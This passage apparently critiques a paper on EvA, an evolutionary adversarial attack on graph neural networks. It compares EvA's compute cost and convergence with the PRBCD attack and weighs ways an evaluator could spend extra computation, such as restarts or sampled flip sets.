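A longer run of EvA can't end with a worse result, because EvA keeps its best candidates from one generation to the next, but it may not improve the result. The paper's claim that more computation can always improve EvA's results is therefore too strong. Its comparison also describes EvA as levelling off, though later than PRBCD.

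PRBCD is still quicker for getting a first result on a large graph. Geisler and colleagues trained a model on arXiv and attacked it with 500 steps of PRBCD in less than two minutes total, on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. The EvA experiments used an Nvidia H100, a much more powerful card, and the divided attack on the same graph required about 1.3 million evaluations.

Besides running PRBCD for longer or with larger blocks, an evaluator could use extra computation to run it four or five times with different random blocks and keep the graph with the lowest accuracy. This would roughly match EvA's workload on CoraML, but restarts alone are unlikely to close a gap of 16.5 points unless PRBCD's results vary widely from run to run. The evaluator could also draw thousands of sets of flips from PRBCD's final probabilities and choose among them by accuracy, as Heijmans and colleagues did with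 50 sets and PR-AUC. Each set would need only one forward pass.
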